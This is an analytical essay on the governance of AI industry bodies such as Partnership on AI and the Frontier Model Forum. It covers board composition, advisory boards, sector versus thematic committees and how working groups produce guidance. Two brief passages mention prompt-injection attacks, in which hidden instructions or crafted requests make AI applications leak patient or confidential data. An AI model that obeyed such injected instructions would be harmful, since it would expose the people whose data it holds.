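The safety criterion demands more than signing a list of principles, because an applicant has to let others inspect some of its procedures. But it mostly tests whether documents and processes exist. A company can qualify with a review process that could delay a release, even if the process has never delayed one. The criteria apply at entry and include no schedule for rechecking existing members, and the members themselves would have to do any rechecking. A regular review by someone outside the membership would make the criterion much stronger.

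The three-year commitment also reduces how much a company saves in fees if it leaves early to escape a body's discipline. But companies of this size would not decide whether to leave based on the fee, and the embarrassment of a public departure is probably a stronger deterrent.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can join | Companies and non-profits that the board approves | Developers that meet tests of capability, safety and commitment |
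| Who pays | Companies and foundations, in roughly equal parts | Member companies |
| Who sits on the board | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | One director appointed by each member company, and at first the executive director |
| What binds a company to stay | An annual gift, which it can stop | A promise of at least three years' support |
| Formal place for outsiders | Half the board, steering committees and an expert council | None on the board |

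Which arrangement is better depends on the body's purpose. A company will hesitate to describe a serious weakness in its model to a board that includes campaigners and journalists, who would have to choose between keeping the secret and warning the public. A board made up only of companies is therefore reasonable for a body that mainly exchanges confidential information about threats. But the Forum also writes best practices and supports the development of standards that other people may have to accept. The case for giving outsiders votes is much stronger for this work, because the members are describing how the public should expect them to behave.

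A single body could divide the two jobs. Only its member companies would take part in the confidential exchange, and a separate group, with outsiders holding at least half the votes, would have to approve any guidance the body publishes. Companies would lose some control over the text, but customers and officials would give it more weight.

The Forum was also very new when it filed that first return. It had a conflict-of-interest policy that required directors to disclose relevant interests every year, but no whistleblower policy and no audited accounts. It had hired its first employee beyond the executive director only in March 2024, so these gaps may be poor evidence of how it runs today. A founder can still learn from them to write a whistleblower policy before the body handles its first sensitive report.

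### What gives an advisory board some weight

A body whose members are unwilling to give outsiders votes often offers them seats on an advisory board instead. The board can bring in a toxicologist or a trade unionist whom no member employs, and advisers may speak more freely than directors because they have no legal duty to the organisation. But it can also make decisions appear to have the support of distinguished advisers who never discussed them. Four arrangements largely determine which of these happens.

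If a chief executive appoints the advisers and can drop them, it is easy not to reappoint the most persistent critic. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, has an advisory panel nominated by the governments of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The report's chair therefore can't simply choose sympathetic colleagues, although government nominees have their own loyalties. IAPP's *AI Governance Center Advisory Board*, at an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, issues a yearly call for volunteers. An open call widens the pool of candidates, but somebody still has to choose among them.

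An advisory board may also contain few outsiders. In an undated announcement, the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, listed advisers from American Express, Ernst & Young, IBM and Microsoft. They may know a great deal about putting AI into use, and a young organisation may need that knowledge, but these advisers can't provide a check on industry because they work in it.

Advisers' access to information matters just as much. People who receive a finished report a week before publication can only correct its wording. To test its premises, they need early drafts, the evidence behind them and a record of what the members rejected. The body may require a confidentiality agreement in return. That agreement should cover only particular documents and have an end date, because an adviser who can never discuss anything learned in the role can't tell the public that the body ignored good advice,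 which is the main sanction advisers have.

A body can make advice harder to ignore by publishing it, or at least a summary, and promising to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. Meta has made a promise of this kind to its Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its content decisions, and answers the board's policy recommendations in public. Meta can still refuse a recommendation, but when it gives its reasons, other people can examine them, and a careless reason can embarrass the company more than the original decision did.

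Choosing outsiders can be difficult, as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism shows. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. Its shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos helps one platform recognise material that another has found. When the forum became a separate non-profit, company representatives kept control of its operating board. The forum added an Independent Advisory Committee of government officials, staff of international organisations, academics and members of civil society groups.

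In a joint letter in 2020, Human Rights Watch and other rights groups said they feared that officials on the committee would press companies to remove lawful speech without going through a court. They also complained that outsiders could not properly check how the companies were using the database. A committee can therefore be independent of the companies and still alarm the people it was supposed to reassure. An AI body that invites a security agency to advise it should expect the same objection and consider separate groups for officials and campaigners.

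### The Frontier Model Forum's missing advisory board

When it launched in July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised to establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities, with members from a range of backgrounds. It repeated the plan in October, when it appointed Meserole, as Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) reported. In September 2024 it was still saying that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work.

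The Frontier Model Forum had removed that sentence from its governance page by September 2026. The page now describes only the executive director and the operating board of members' representatives. The Forum's website menu does not list an advisory board either, and the Forum does not seem to have announced any members of one.

The public record does not show what happened. The Forum may have abandoned the plan, postponed it indefinitely or consulted a group in private. Abandonment seems most likely, since an organisation that had recruited distinguished advisers would normally announce it. The Forum may have had a sensible reason, such as the difficulty of showing advisers confidential material from six competitors. If so, its silence is harder to defend than the decision, because it could explain the reason in a paragraph.

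The Forum's description of its aims has also changed. In 2024 one aim was to advance "independent research" as well as the science of frontier AI safety, but the current version mentions only the science of safety and security. An edit to a web page is weak evidence of a change in policy, particularly as the Forum still pays for outside research through the AI Safety Fund. But the promised advisory board was the only formal role for outsiders in the Forum's governance, and nothing has visibly replaced it. Outsiders can comment on some drafts, such as the jailbreak framework, but the members decide what to do with the comments.

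### The Partnership's expert council

Partnership on AI already had outsiders on its board when it created an advisory body of researchers, the SAIGE Council, in 2025. It had first brought 22 experts to Chicago to suggest neglected research topics and comment on the proposed structure. The topics they raised included AI's effects on people's cognitive development, its use in education, how to assess its environmental impact and how to track job losses. The Council then took on five subjects: AI agents, relations between people and AI, the environment, democracy and human connection, and labour.

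The original 13 members included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the philosopher David Danks and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. Most worked at universities or non-profits. Three worked at companies that develop or distribute AI: Joaquin Quiñonero Candela at OpenAI, Abigail Sellen at Microsoft and Sasha Luccioni at Hugging Face. Candela, who has since left OpenAI, had also sat on the Partnership's board for several years. Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* listed his affiliation on the board as Facebook.

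In its launch announcement, Partnership on AI gives the Council two roles that are hard to combine: acting as an "internal advisor" and ensuring that the Partnership's work meets the highest standards of independence. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, chairs the Council. This is convenient for research advice, because she has the power to act on it, but it is a poor way to protect independence, because she leads the discussion of work for which she is responsible. The simplest improvement would be to let the Council's members elect their own chair and invite the chief executive to attend.

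Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* says the Council advises on the new strategic plan, with the "ultimate goal" of developing a Public Roadmap jointly with the Partnership. The roadmap may make some of the Council's advice public. It will show what the two agreed on, but probably not what the Council wanted and failed to get. The Partnership has not announced any duty to publish the Council's separate advice or to answer it.

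### Why Access Now left

In October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership after about a year. Its published letter is unusually useful evidence, because disappointed members of such bodies more often just stop attending meetings.

Access Now gave reasons concerning both the Partnership and policy. It had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership, and had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. On policy, it wanted human rights impact assessments and firm prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It objected to approaches based on ethics, risk management or trying out systems under relaxed rules. It wrote that members' views differed so much that their joint publications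 were of little use to it.

The dispute over facial recognition shows how hard agreement would have been. VentureBeat pointed out that the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans on its use. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

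Lyons replied that the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. She said that its programmes were only two years old and that changing industry practice took time, but that corporate members had already made some incremental choices because of their involvement. She said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw, and that the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the subject internally. She declined to name those companies.

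Neither account settles how much influence civil society had. Access Now was one of more than 100 members, over half of them non-profits or similar groups, and it wanted a ban that a body working by consensus was never likely to adopt. Its failure to win one does not prove that the Partnership ignored civil society. The Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants before trial, so it could reject a use of AI outright. But Lyons's defence depended on changes that outsiders could not check. VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so readers could not tell whether civil society groups had shaped it.

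In June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to American police. The Partnership had stayed neutral on this issue, so the announcements also gave Access Now some reason to think its time was better spent elsewhere. They do not prove that protest works better than membership, and the Partnership's discussions may have made the companies more willing to act.

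### What the Partnership has changed since

The Partnership has added many places for outsiders since 2020. It created a Policy Steering Committee, and *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee* linked this to a need for more civil society and global representation. In 2023 it set up a task force, including people from industry, universities and civil society, to involve people affected by AI more directly in creating it. It later added committees on Europe and on business use of AI, as well as the SAIGE Council. The board gained directors from the ACLU, the Ford Foundation and two universities in one group of appointments, and Colclough joined the board later.

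Some of its work has also become easier to trace to particular organisations. Eighteen supporters of its framework on synthetic media (images, sound and video made with AI) have submitted case studies. The last group came from Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. Because these case studies are named, readers have something to check, unlike with Lyons's unnamed examples.

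Partnership on AI's rules on votes and money have hardly changed. An earlier governance page has the same provisions on equal seats, unearmarked gifts and directors' distance from projects. Access Now complained that companies did not respond to civil society. Its complaint was not about the number of seats, so there was no particular reason to change the rule on equal seats. But most of the additions since then are advisory, and more advisers would not by themselves have met that complaint.

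The 2025 annual report lists the ACLU, Article 19 and Data & Society among the partners, along with newer arrivals such as Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. It does not list Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all of which VentureBeat described as members in 2020. The list gives no dates or reasons, and a charity may leave because it lacks staff. Even so, when three of the world's best-known rights organisations are missing from a body that once included them, the body should find out why, for example through inexpensive exit interviews, and publish what it learns.

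### The record of older multistakeholder bodies

Access Now's experience resembles a pattern in older industries. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studies multistakeholder initiatives, examined 40 international bodies that set human rights standards for companies. They included the Forest Stewardship Council and the Fair Labor Association, which deals with conditions in factories and on farms. These mature organisations have written standards, and many also have auditors and complaint procedures, so they had more ways to influence companies than most AI bodies have.

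MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not been effective at holding companies accountable for abuses, protecting people from abuse or helping victims obtain a remedy. One reason was that the people at risk, such as workers and residents near a mine, rarely had seats on the boards, though professional campaigners often did. Civil society groups also had fewer people and less money than companies for attending meetings and reading drafts, and the need for compromise made it hard for them to press for fundamental change. MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives were useful for learning, dialogue and building trust, but it objected to treating them as a substitute for regulation.

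The comparison has limits. Partnership on AI does not inspect its members or promise a remedy to victims, so it can't fail at those tasks. The study found little evidence that the initiatives protected people, but some may have done good that they didn't record. There is also no group of similar industries without such initiatives to compare them with, so we can't tell what companies would have done anyway.

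Its findings on participation apply more readily to AI because the same imbalance exists there. A large developer can assign several lawyers and researchers to a working group, while a charity may have one person covering AI along with privacy and online speech. An equal seat does little for someone who hasn't had time to read the papers. A body that wants useful opposition should give smaller organisations a fixed allowance for preparation as well as travel. The money should come from the general budget and follow a published scale, so that a company can't reward an agreeable participant.

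The study also suggests asking who is missing from the non-company half. If an AI body writes guidance on hiring software, a university professor and a foundation officer can be excellent directors, but neither is likely to have a job application rejected by that software. Trade unions, patients' associations and tenants' groups are closer to the people AI systems affect. Their representatives will usually know less about how models work, so the body will have to spend time explaining, which is reasonable when the guidance affects them.

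### Influence or only presence

A list of members reveals who is present. To find out whether outsiders have influence, a prospective member, journalist or funder can ask these questions of the body's staff and, separately, of the outsiders themselves:

- What have the outsiders stopped or changed against the wishes of most companies? One dated example, with the text before and after, is worth more than a long description of the consultation process.
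- Can they put a subject on the agenda? If every topic needs the companies' support, the most sensitive ones may never reach a vote. Facial recognition and the market power of large developers would have been good tests at the Partnership in 2020.
- When do they first see a draft? If the companies have already negotiated it among themselves, they will be reluctant to reopen the bargain.
- Who chose them, and who can end their term? A fixed term and removal only for a stated cause protect an adviser who becomes inconvenient.
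- Must anyone answer them in writing, and has the body ever published advice that it rejected? A record in which the body accepted everything may mean that the advisers had learned what not to suggest.
- May they publish a dissent, or explain in public why they left? Access Now could do so, and outsiders know much more about the Partnership as a result.
- Who pays for the hours they spend on the work, and would that money continue if they opposed the largest donor?
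- Which outsiders have left in the past five years, and what reasons do they give? The staff may describe a departure as a change of priorities, so it is best to telephone the people who left.

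## Dividing the work between sector committees and thematic groups

The founders of a cross-sector AI body also have to decide what each committee covers. A sector committee brings together people who share customers and regulators, while a thematic group draws people from any industry who understand a particular problem. Most bodies have both, and some divide the work by region or by members' jobs.

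### What a sector committee does

A sector committee turns general advice about AI into guidance that people in one industry can use. Two groups have published enough to show how this works. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, runs a working group made up mainly of private companies, and this working group has a healthcare sub-group. Hub France IA, an association with more than 300 members according to its *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*, had a banking group.

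The committee first collects the industry's uses of AI. The working group's plan, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025), lists three in healthcare: drafting discharge summaries, explaining treatment to patients and advising consumers on diet and exercise. It also lists what could go wrong. For example, a hospital can't rely on a tool for its records if the tool produces a different summary each time from the same notes.

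The French group consisted of model-risk staff from La Banque Postale, BNP Paribas and Société Générale, who met twice a month. According to Hub France IA's *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d'IA* (2023), each bank drew up its own list of risks and controls before the group combined them into 35 risks and picked a top ten. Separate lists take longer, but they keep one bank's concerns from dominating the shared list, and a risk that several banks find independently is probably real.

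Next, the committee matches general principles to the industry's existing law and regulators. In *Mettre en œuvre une surveillance efficace de l’IA dans le secteur financier*, Denis Beau (2025), first deputy governor of the Banque de France, describes the European Union's AI Act as a horizontal framework added to each sector's own rules. Fitting the two together takes detailed knowledge. According to a presentation by ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, an AI system counts as high-risk if it assesses whether someone is creditworthy enough to get an essential service, but not if it only sets the interest rate or if its main purpose is to detect fraud. A bank that uses one model both to set rates and to help decide whom to refuse therefore can't rely on the exception for pricing. A general group on the AI Act could easily miss this problem, which a banker would probably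 raise at the first meeting.

The Japanese group faced a similar boundary. Software that supports diagnosis or treatment decisions already needs approval under Japan's medical devices law. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) therefore excludes it and covers text-based products outside that law, such as documentation tools and health chatbots. The guide also covers unintended use, because some people will use these chatbots for diagnosis anyway. Thirteen government departments and agencies, including the health ministry, observe the wider working group, so the companies can check their reading of the law with the officials who apply it.

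The committee then writes its guidance. The healthcare group took ten headings from the institute's general guide of 2024, including privacy, robustness and explainability, and set out the risks and checks for each in a health product. It also wrote checklists for five phases of a product's life, from design to operation. According to a timetable in slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute, the group chose use cases, wrote test scenarios, and then ran trial evaluations while it drafted the guide, all within about a year.

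Some problems are too big for a sector committee, and it has to pass them to the whole body. Awarefy, a member of the healthcare group, makes a mental-health app that encourages users in distress to consult a specialist. Some users reply that they are asking the AI because they can't get help elsewhere. A committee of health-software companies can't make up for inadequate access to care. The whole body could take the matter to government, or at least discuss how far such apps should go when no specialist is available.

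Other problems occur in every industry. SherLOCK, a member of the same group that tests AI systems, mentions reports of attackers using hidden instructions to make an AI application release patients' personal data from a medical database. The same attack could expose a bank's customer records. A healthcare committee should hand this problem to a security group instead of inventing its own defence.

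In the Japanese plan, the sector groups identify problems from real uses, the cross-sector groups turn these into general methods, and the sector groups then apply the methods. Work has also passed from one sector to others at Hub France IA. Its banking group wrote a 68-page guide, *Opérationnaliser la gestion des risques des systèmes d’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024). The association's AI Act group then used the guide's phases and steps as the frame for its own advice sheets, so a manufacturer can now use a process that bankers worked out. The sheets include *Modélisation* (2025), on building and choosing a model, and *Transfert au métier*, on putting an AI system into everyday use.

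### How existing bodies divide the work

The AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee at techUK chooses which AI problems the association should take up, acting as an "issue filter", in the words of its terms of reference. It meets every quarter, with online updates in between, and working groups on particular issues meet as needed. Members serve two-year terms, and no company can have more than one seat. The filter keeps staff from chasing every member's concern. But the committee is also the "single point of oversight" for AI at techUK, so an issue it rejects has no obvious second route. Members can at least read the meeting notes to see what it has taken up.

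techUK also has councils for particular industries. Its Justice and Emergency Services Council for 2026 to 2028 has 28 members, nine from small and medium-sized companies and 19 from larger ones, according to techUK (2026). They are leaders of technology companies and not police officers or court staff, so this is a committee of firms that sell to the sector.

A body can also compare industries without setting up a standing AI committee for each. In June 2025 techUK held a series of events on AI assurance in justice and emergency services, finance, education, health and social care, and defence. The resulting report, *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), found much general expertise within the sectors, but their risks, regulation and working constraints affected which ethical principles they put first. Health and defence also had more money for AI pilots than education and justice.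 techUK recommended building on existing frameworks instead of creating new ones, adapting them to each sector, and setting up formal ways for sectors to learn from one another. Events are an inexpensive way to find such differences, but nobody is then responsible for keeping the findings up to date.

The AI Assurance Consortium's Industry Advisory Group also spans industries, since techUK wants it to connect companies that build assurance tools with buyers of AI. According to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, techUK can turn for sector knowledge to its coalition of trade associations, which also includes TheCityUK for financial services. The associations' members use AI in their own businesses, and techUK would struggle to recruit as many users itself.

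Partnership on AI has one committee for organisations that use AI and another for Europe. It listed 11 first members of its Enterprise AI Steering Committee, including Mastercard and JP Morgan Chase, software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Its European Steering Committee started with 18 members, when 25 of the Partnership's 140 partners had their headquarters in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The European committee's tasks include reviewing how the new EU Code of Practice is working and how the code fits with other frameworks. Members of a regional committee face the same laws, as members of a sector committee do.

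Four organisations (Mastercard, JP Morgan Chase, Mozilla and the law firm A&O Shearman) were on both lists, though different people represented them on each. The overlap should help each committee keep track of the other's work, but it also gives those four a say in both. Neither is a sector committee. A bank and IKEA's largest retailer can usefully discuss how to audit an AI supplier, but they have little to tell each other about credit law.

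The Frontier Model Forum divides its work by type of risk, which makes sense because all its members build the same kind of product. Five of the 18 issue briefs on its publications list are specifically about biology. Between December 2024 and July 2025, these covered how to classify safety tests, then how much detail to report, then thresholds for dangerous capability, and then safeguards against misuse. A group that switched industries every few months could hardly have built up work in that order. Other publications cover the Forum's remaining workstreams, and one deals with nuclear security. The division isn't strict, since a July 2026 brief covers multilingual testing for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

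The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, divides its work by function. The coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* lists seven committees: operations, readiness and adoption, data governance, procurement, industry relations, use cases and community engagement. Only agencies and civil society groups can join the procurement committee, so public buyers can discuss contracts without vendors present. The industry relations committee deals with vendors.

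Hub France IA, the Japanese institute and Bitkom (Germany's digital association) all have groups for specific sectors. Hub France IA lists groups for health and for transport and logistics, alongside thematic groups on the AI Act, security, ethics and generative AI. It also has groups for human resources and maintenance, functions found in almost every industry. The Japanese working group started with two sector groups, healthcare and robotics, and two cross-sector ones, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets set requirements). A committee list from Bitkom (2023) includes artificial intelligence alongside digital health, banking, insurance, automated driving and farming.

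A report that names an industry is weaker evidence that the body has a committee for it. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), from the German AI association KI Bundesverband, has chapters on seven industries, including cars, health and retail, but a few people can write a chapter without forming a lasting committee.

| Body | How it divides AI work | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| techUK | One committee for AI, plus councils for industries | The views of buyers, since suppliers hold most seats |
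| Partnership on AI | By role (enterprise users) and region (Europe) | Rules that apply to only one industry |
| Frontier Model Forum | By type of severe risk | Harms that depend on how a customer uses the model |
| GovAI Coalition | By function, such as procurement | Differences between, say, a police force and a library |
| Hub France IA | By industry, function and theme | Overlaps among its many groups |
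| Japan AI Safety Institute | By industry and evaluation method | Industries that don't yet have a group |
| Bitkom | By industry and technology | AI questions that fall between two groups |

### When to divide by industry and when by theme

A sector committee should probably lead on a question if the right answer would change when the same AI system moved to another industry. After its first year, the Japanese working group concluded that the nature of a risk changes with the sector, the use and the user. For example, an invented sentence in a discharge summary might lead a doctor to give the wrong drug, while the same kind of error in a delivery note might send a pallet to the wrong depot.

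Sectors differ in their customers as well as in their harms and laws. Someone who dislikes a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but techUK points out that people who depend on a public service often have no other provider, so a bad system may not lose any users. A committee on public services therefore needs to think harder about complaints and appeals than a retail committee does.

Dividing by theme works better when the problem comes from the model itself. One general-purpose model may draft letters in a bank, summarise notes in a hospital and answer residents' questions for a city. If a cleverly worded request can make it reveal confidential data, five sector committees might write five tests and send the developer five different requests. A single security group that includes the developer could agree on one test and ask for one repair. Specialists are also scarce, and a body may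 know only two people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. They shouldn't have to explain it separately to each sector committee.

Many problems need work from a thematic group first and then from sector committees. A thematic group on testing can work out how to measure how often a model invents facts. The health committee then decides what rate is tolerable in a discharge summary, and the banking committee does the same for replies to complaints. According to the Japanese health guide, criteria for "how much safety is enough" are still underdeveloped, especially in healthcare. A testing specialist can't set those criteria alone, because they depend on what happens to patients when the system is wrong and on how often a tired doctor makes the same mistake.

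Some problems suit a group organised around a business function better than one organised around a sector or a broad theme. Software that sorts job applications raises much the same questions at a bank and at a supermarket, and both must follow the same employment law. Hub France IA's human resources group is better placed to discuss these questions than a banking group or a general ethics group, because it brings together the people who buy and use the software.

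### An example with 60 members

Suppose a body has 60 members, 12 from each of five industries, and wants to work on testing, security, transparency and data. It could set up a group for every combination of industry and topic, such as security in health or transparency in banking. If each member joined one group, that would make 20 groups of three. It could instead set up five sector committees and two thematic groups, on testing and security, which would make seven groups of eight or nine.

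| | Grid of 20 groups | Five sector committees and two thematic groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members in each group | 3 | 8 or 9 |
| Meetings a year, if each group meets quarterly | 80 | 28 |
| Individual attendances a year, if everybody comes | 240 | 240 |
| Staff time, at two days per meeting | 160 days | 56 days |
| Pairs of groups that might duplicate each other's work | 190 | 21 |

Each member attends four meetings a year with or without the grid, but the grid requires staff to prepare 52 more meetings and watch for overlaps among many more groups.

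The groups of three are also vulnerable to absences. If each member has a 70% chance of turning up, independently of the others, about 22% of the grid's meetings, or 17 a year, will be wasted because only one person or nobody comes. In a group of eight, the chance of this is about one in 800. A group of three is also too small to include a developer, a buyer, a lawyer and someone who can speak for the public.

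With seven groups, three or four of the 12 members from each industry would sit on the thematic groups instead of their sector committee. Every industry would then have members on both types of body, although those on the thematic groups would have to report back to their sector committee.

The drawback of the smaller structure is that transparency and data have no groups of their own. The body can set up a temporary group for either topic when there is a definite task, or ask two existing groups to meet together. Hub France IA did something similar in June 2025, when its maintenance and AI Act groups held a joint webinar on how the Act affects AI for maintenance (Hub France IA, 2025). It didn't need a permanent group on the subject.

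A body with 600 members could fill the grid with groups of 30, but it would still have to run 80 meetings. Large committees also do a different job from small ones. techUK's AI committee has had 37 members, enough to show what a wide range of companies care about but too many to write a document together. The Japanese healthcare group listed a leader and six other members when it published its guide, so eight or nine people can be enough to produce a substantial document.

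### Where committee structures go wrong

Duplication is hard to avoid when several groups issue guidance for the same industry. A Japanese company with a mental-health app had at least five documents to consider within about two years. The government published its general AI guidelines in April 2024, and the safety institute published its evaluation guide that September. An industry group, the Japan Digital Health Alliance, released the second version of its guide in February 2025, and a mental-health association issued draft guidelines in April. The institute's healthcare guide followed a year later. The documents serve different purposes, but a small company has to read all of them to find out how they differ.

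As a sensible precaution, the institute wrote its healthcare guide jointly with the Alliance's group on generative AI. Ubie, a health technology company, leads the institute's healthcare group, and one of Ubie's staff also led the Alliance's group, according to a speaker biography in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Healthcare Sector* (2026). Shared leadership makes contradictions less likely, but it gives one company a great deal of influence over what counts as safe in its own market. A body with more money could have its own staff check each proposed document against existing ones and reject any that would add too little.

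Duplication between committees can start with how their remits are written. On the GovAI Coalition's website, the procurement committee's description repeats the data governance committee's almost word for word and doesn't mention purchasing. This is probably a copying error, but a new member who wanted to improve AI contracts could reasonably join the wrong committee.

Some issues have no group responsible for them. The Japanese health guide covers AI that works with text, so it leaves out tools that interpret images or speech. It acknowledges that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, bring different risks and may need new headings. A hospital that wants to use a voice assistant now can't wait for the next edition. Whole industries can also lack a group. In *2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026), a talk on the institute's plans, its director, Akiko Murakami, asked ministries to consider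 sector groups in other suitable fields. Until there is one for education, a school with a problem specific to that sector has no obvious place to take it.

The leadership committee should therefore be responsible for every problem that no other group has accepted. It can keep a list with the date each problem arrived and the name of the person dealing with it. If a problem has been on the list for two meetings, the committee should assign it, set up a temporary group or tell the member who raised it that the body won't take it on. A refusal at least lets that member look for help elsewhere.

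A committee of sellers without users is harder to spot, because it may be busy and productive. Hub France IA's transport group produced *L’Intelligence Artificielle au service du Transport et de la Logistique* (2026), a collection of 13 uses of AI with a map of suppliers. Eight of the report's nine named coordinators and contributors worked for technology suppliers or consultancies, and the ninth worked for the Greater Paris authority. The report was meant to answer two questions, what AI can do for a transport organisation and which companies offer it, and neither covers what could go wrong.

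The suppliers also described their own results. Funartech, which optimises deliveries of car parts among factories in the Toyota group, listed first a 53% cut in costs, worth $250 million a year. It explained further down that this figure came from poor data. When Toyota let it use the real data, the saving fell and settled at 30%, then reached 50% after more work. Funartech deserves credit for including this, but a Toyota logistics manager might have put a different figure first. The introduction presents the collection as proof that AI already brings measurable benefits, but the case from Muvraline, whose general manager leads the transport group, lists only expected results.

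Hub France IA's banking group makes a good contrast because its members' employers would bear the losses if a model failed, which gave the members good reason to look for faults. BNP Paribas sent staff from its data office and a risk team to help find a practical way to identify and reduce risks (BNP Paribas, 2022). The group still included no bank customers, and someone wrongly refused a loan because of a model might have identified other risks.

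The Japanese healthcare group was also short of users. Its listed members include Ubie, Awarefy, SherLOCK and a food company, Ajinomoto, but no hospital or patient group. Three members wrote articles for the guide about their own approaches to safety. SherLOCK's article recommends independent testing, which is good advice, but testing is also the company's business. The guide's "primary focus" in rule-making is making sure that excessive regulation doesn't stifle innovation. Patients might have chosen a different priority. The guide does warn against leaning towards the views of any one company, and the institute plans to interview businesses and run pilots to test whether the guide works in practice. The interviews and pilots should include nurses and patients too.

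techUK's AI committee has the same weakness. Nearly all the 37 people on techUK's list worked for suppliers, consultancies or law firms, and the drug company GSK was the clearest exception. That is natural for an association of technology companies and matters little when they are giving their own views on policy. It would matter much more if the committee wrote advice for hospitals. A useful rule for any sector committee is that at least half its members must use AI in that industry and not sell it. If the body can't find enough of them, it should ask the industry's own association to write the guidance with it.

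Groups also stop meeting, often without anyone deciding that they should. techUK tries to prevent this by removing members who miss two quarterly meetings in a row, even if they send apologies, although the chair and staff have the final say. The rule keeps seats occupied, but the members who attend may no longer have anything to do.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a group has finished its work or been abandoned. Hub France IA's banking group published a list of risks in 2022 and its longer guide in 2024, but is missing from the association's list of working groups for 2025. It may have completed its work, which the AI Act group's sheets have kept in use. techUK's page on its AI committee still shows the group formed in August 2024 for a term ending in 2026, though there may be a new committee that the website doesn't mention yet.

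A body can avoid the confusion by setting a closing date for every group when it starts. Members who want to continue should have to name the next piece of work and the people who will do it. Otherwise, the body should announce that the group has closed and put someone in charge of its documents, because a bank that follows a guide from 2024 needs to know whom to contact when the law changes.

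## Running a working group from charter to published guidance

A working group has to produce something that people outside it can use. Partnership on AI and MLCommons have both described in some detail how they did this. Partnership on AI wrote a framework for synthetic media (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video), and MLCommons built AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers.

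| | Synthetic media framework | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groundwork | The Partnership convened experts on AI-generated media in May 2019 | Peter Mattson of Google spent nine months in 2023 assembling a team |
| Start | January 2022 | 26 October 2023 |
| Outside comment | Public submissions during the drafting | Trial version 0.5, April 2024 |
| Publication | 27 February 2023 | Version 1.0, 4 December 2024 |
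| Follow-up | Case studies from March 2024, further recommendations in June 2025 | French version, February 2025 |

Each project took a little over 13 months from its formal start to publication, but each built on a long period of earlier work. A new group without that groundwork will probably need more time.

### The charter and the end date

At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, a working group's charter sets out the group's scope, the documents it will produce and how it makes decisions. Mozilla's *W3C Charter Development and Review* explains that the charter also has a fixed duration, after which the group needs an extension or a renewal.

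A fixed end date helps busy specialists agree to join, and it gives the chair a reason to close an argument. A standing group is better at maintaining work that dates quickly, such as a test of AI models. MLCommons kept its group open but set a deadline for its benchmark, an approach most groups would do well to copy. In April 2024, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, promised version 1.0 by the end of the year, and MLCommons released it four weeks early.

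A narrow scope also makes the work easier to finish. The trial version of AILuminate covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The Partnership left out AI-written text, copyright and the future of work. But a narrow scope can exclude important dangers. AILuminate 1.0 tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation.

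### Choosing a chair and an editor

The chair runs the meetings, and the editor controls the text. One person can do both jobs in a small group, but a chair who has written the draft may find it hard to be fair to people who want to change it.

Members can elect the chair. At Avnu Alliance, an industry body for computer networking, work groups elect their chairs by simple majority for one-year terms (Avnu Alliance, 2024). A chair who stops working for one of the alliance's "promoter" companies loses the post. An election gives the chair some authority over the other members, and the short term makes a poor choice easy to correct. But the employment rule excludes academics and campaigners.

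Alternatively, the person who built the group can lead it. Mattson, the president of MLCommons, chaired the AILuminate group with two academics, Percy Liang of Stanford and Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology. Few people could have recruited so many competitors. But Mattson works at Google, which makes chatbots of the kind that AILuminate grades, so the academic co-chairs were a sensible precaution.

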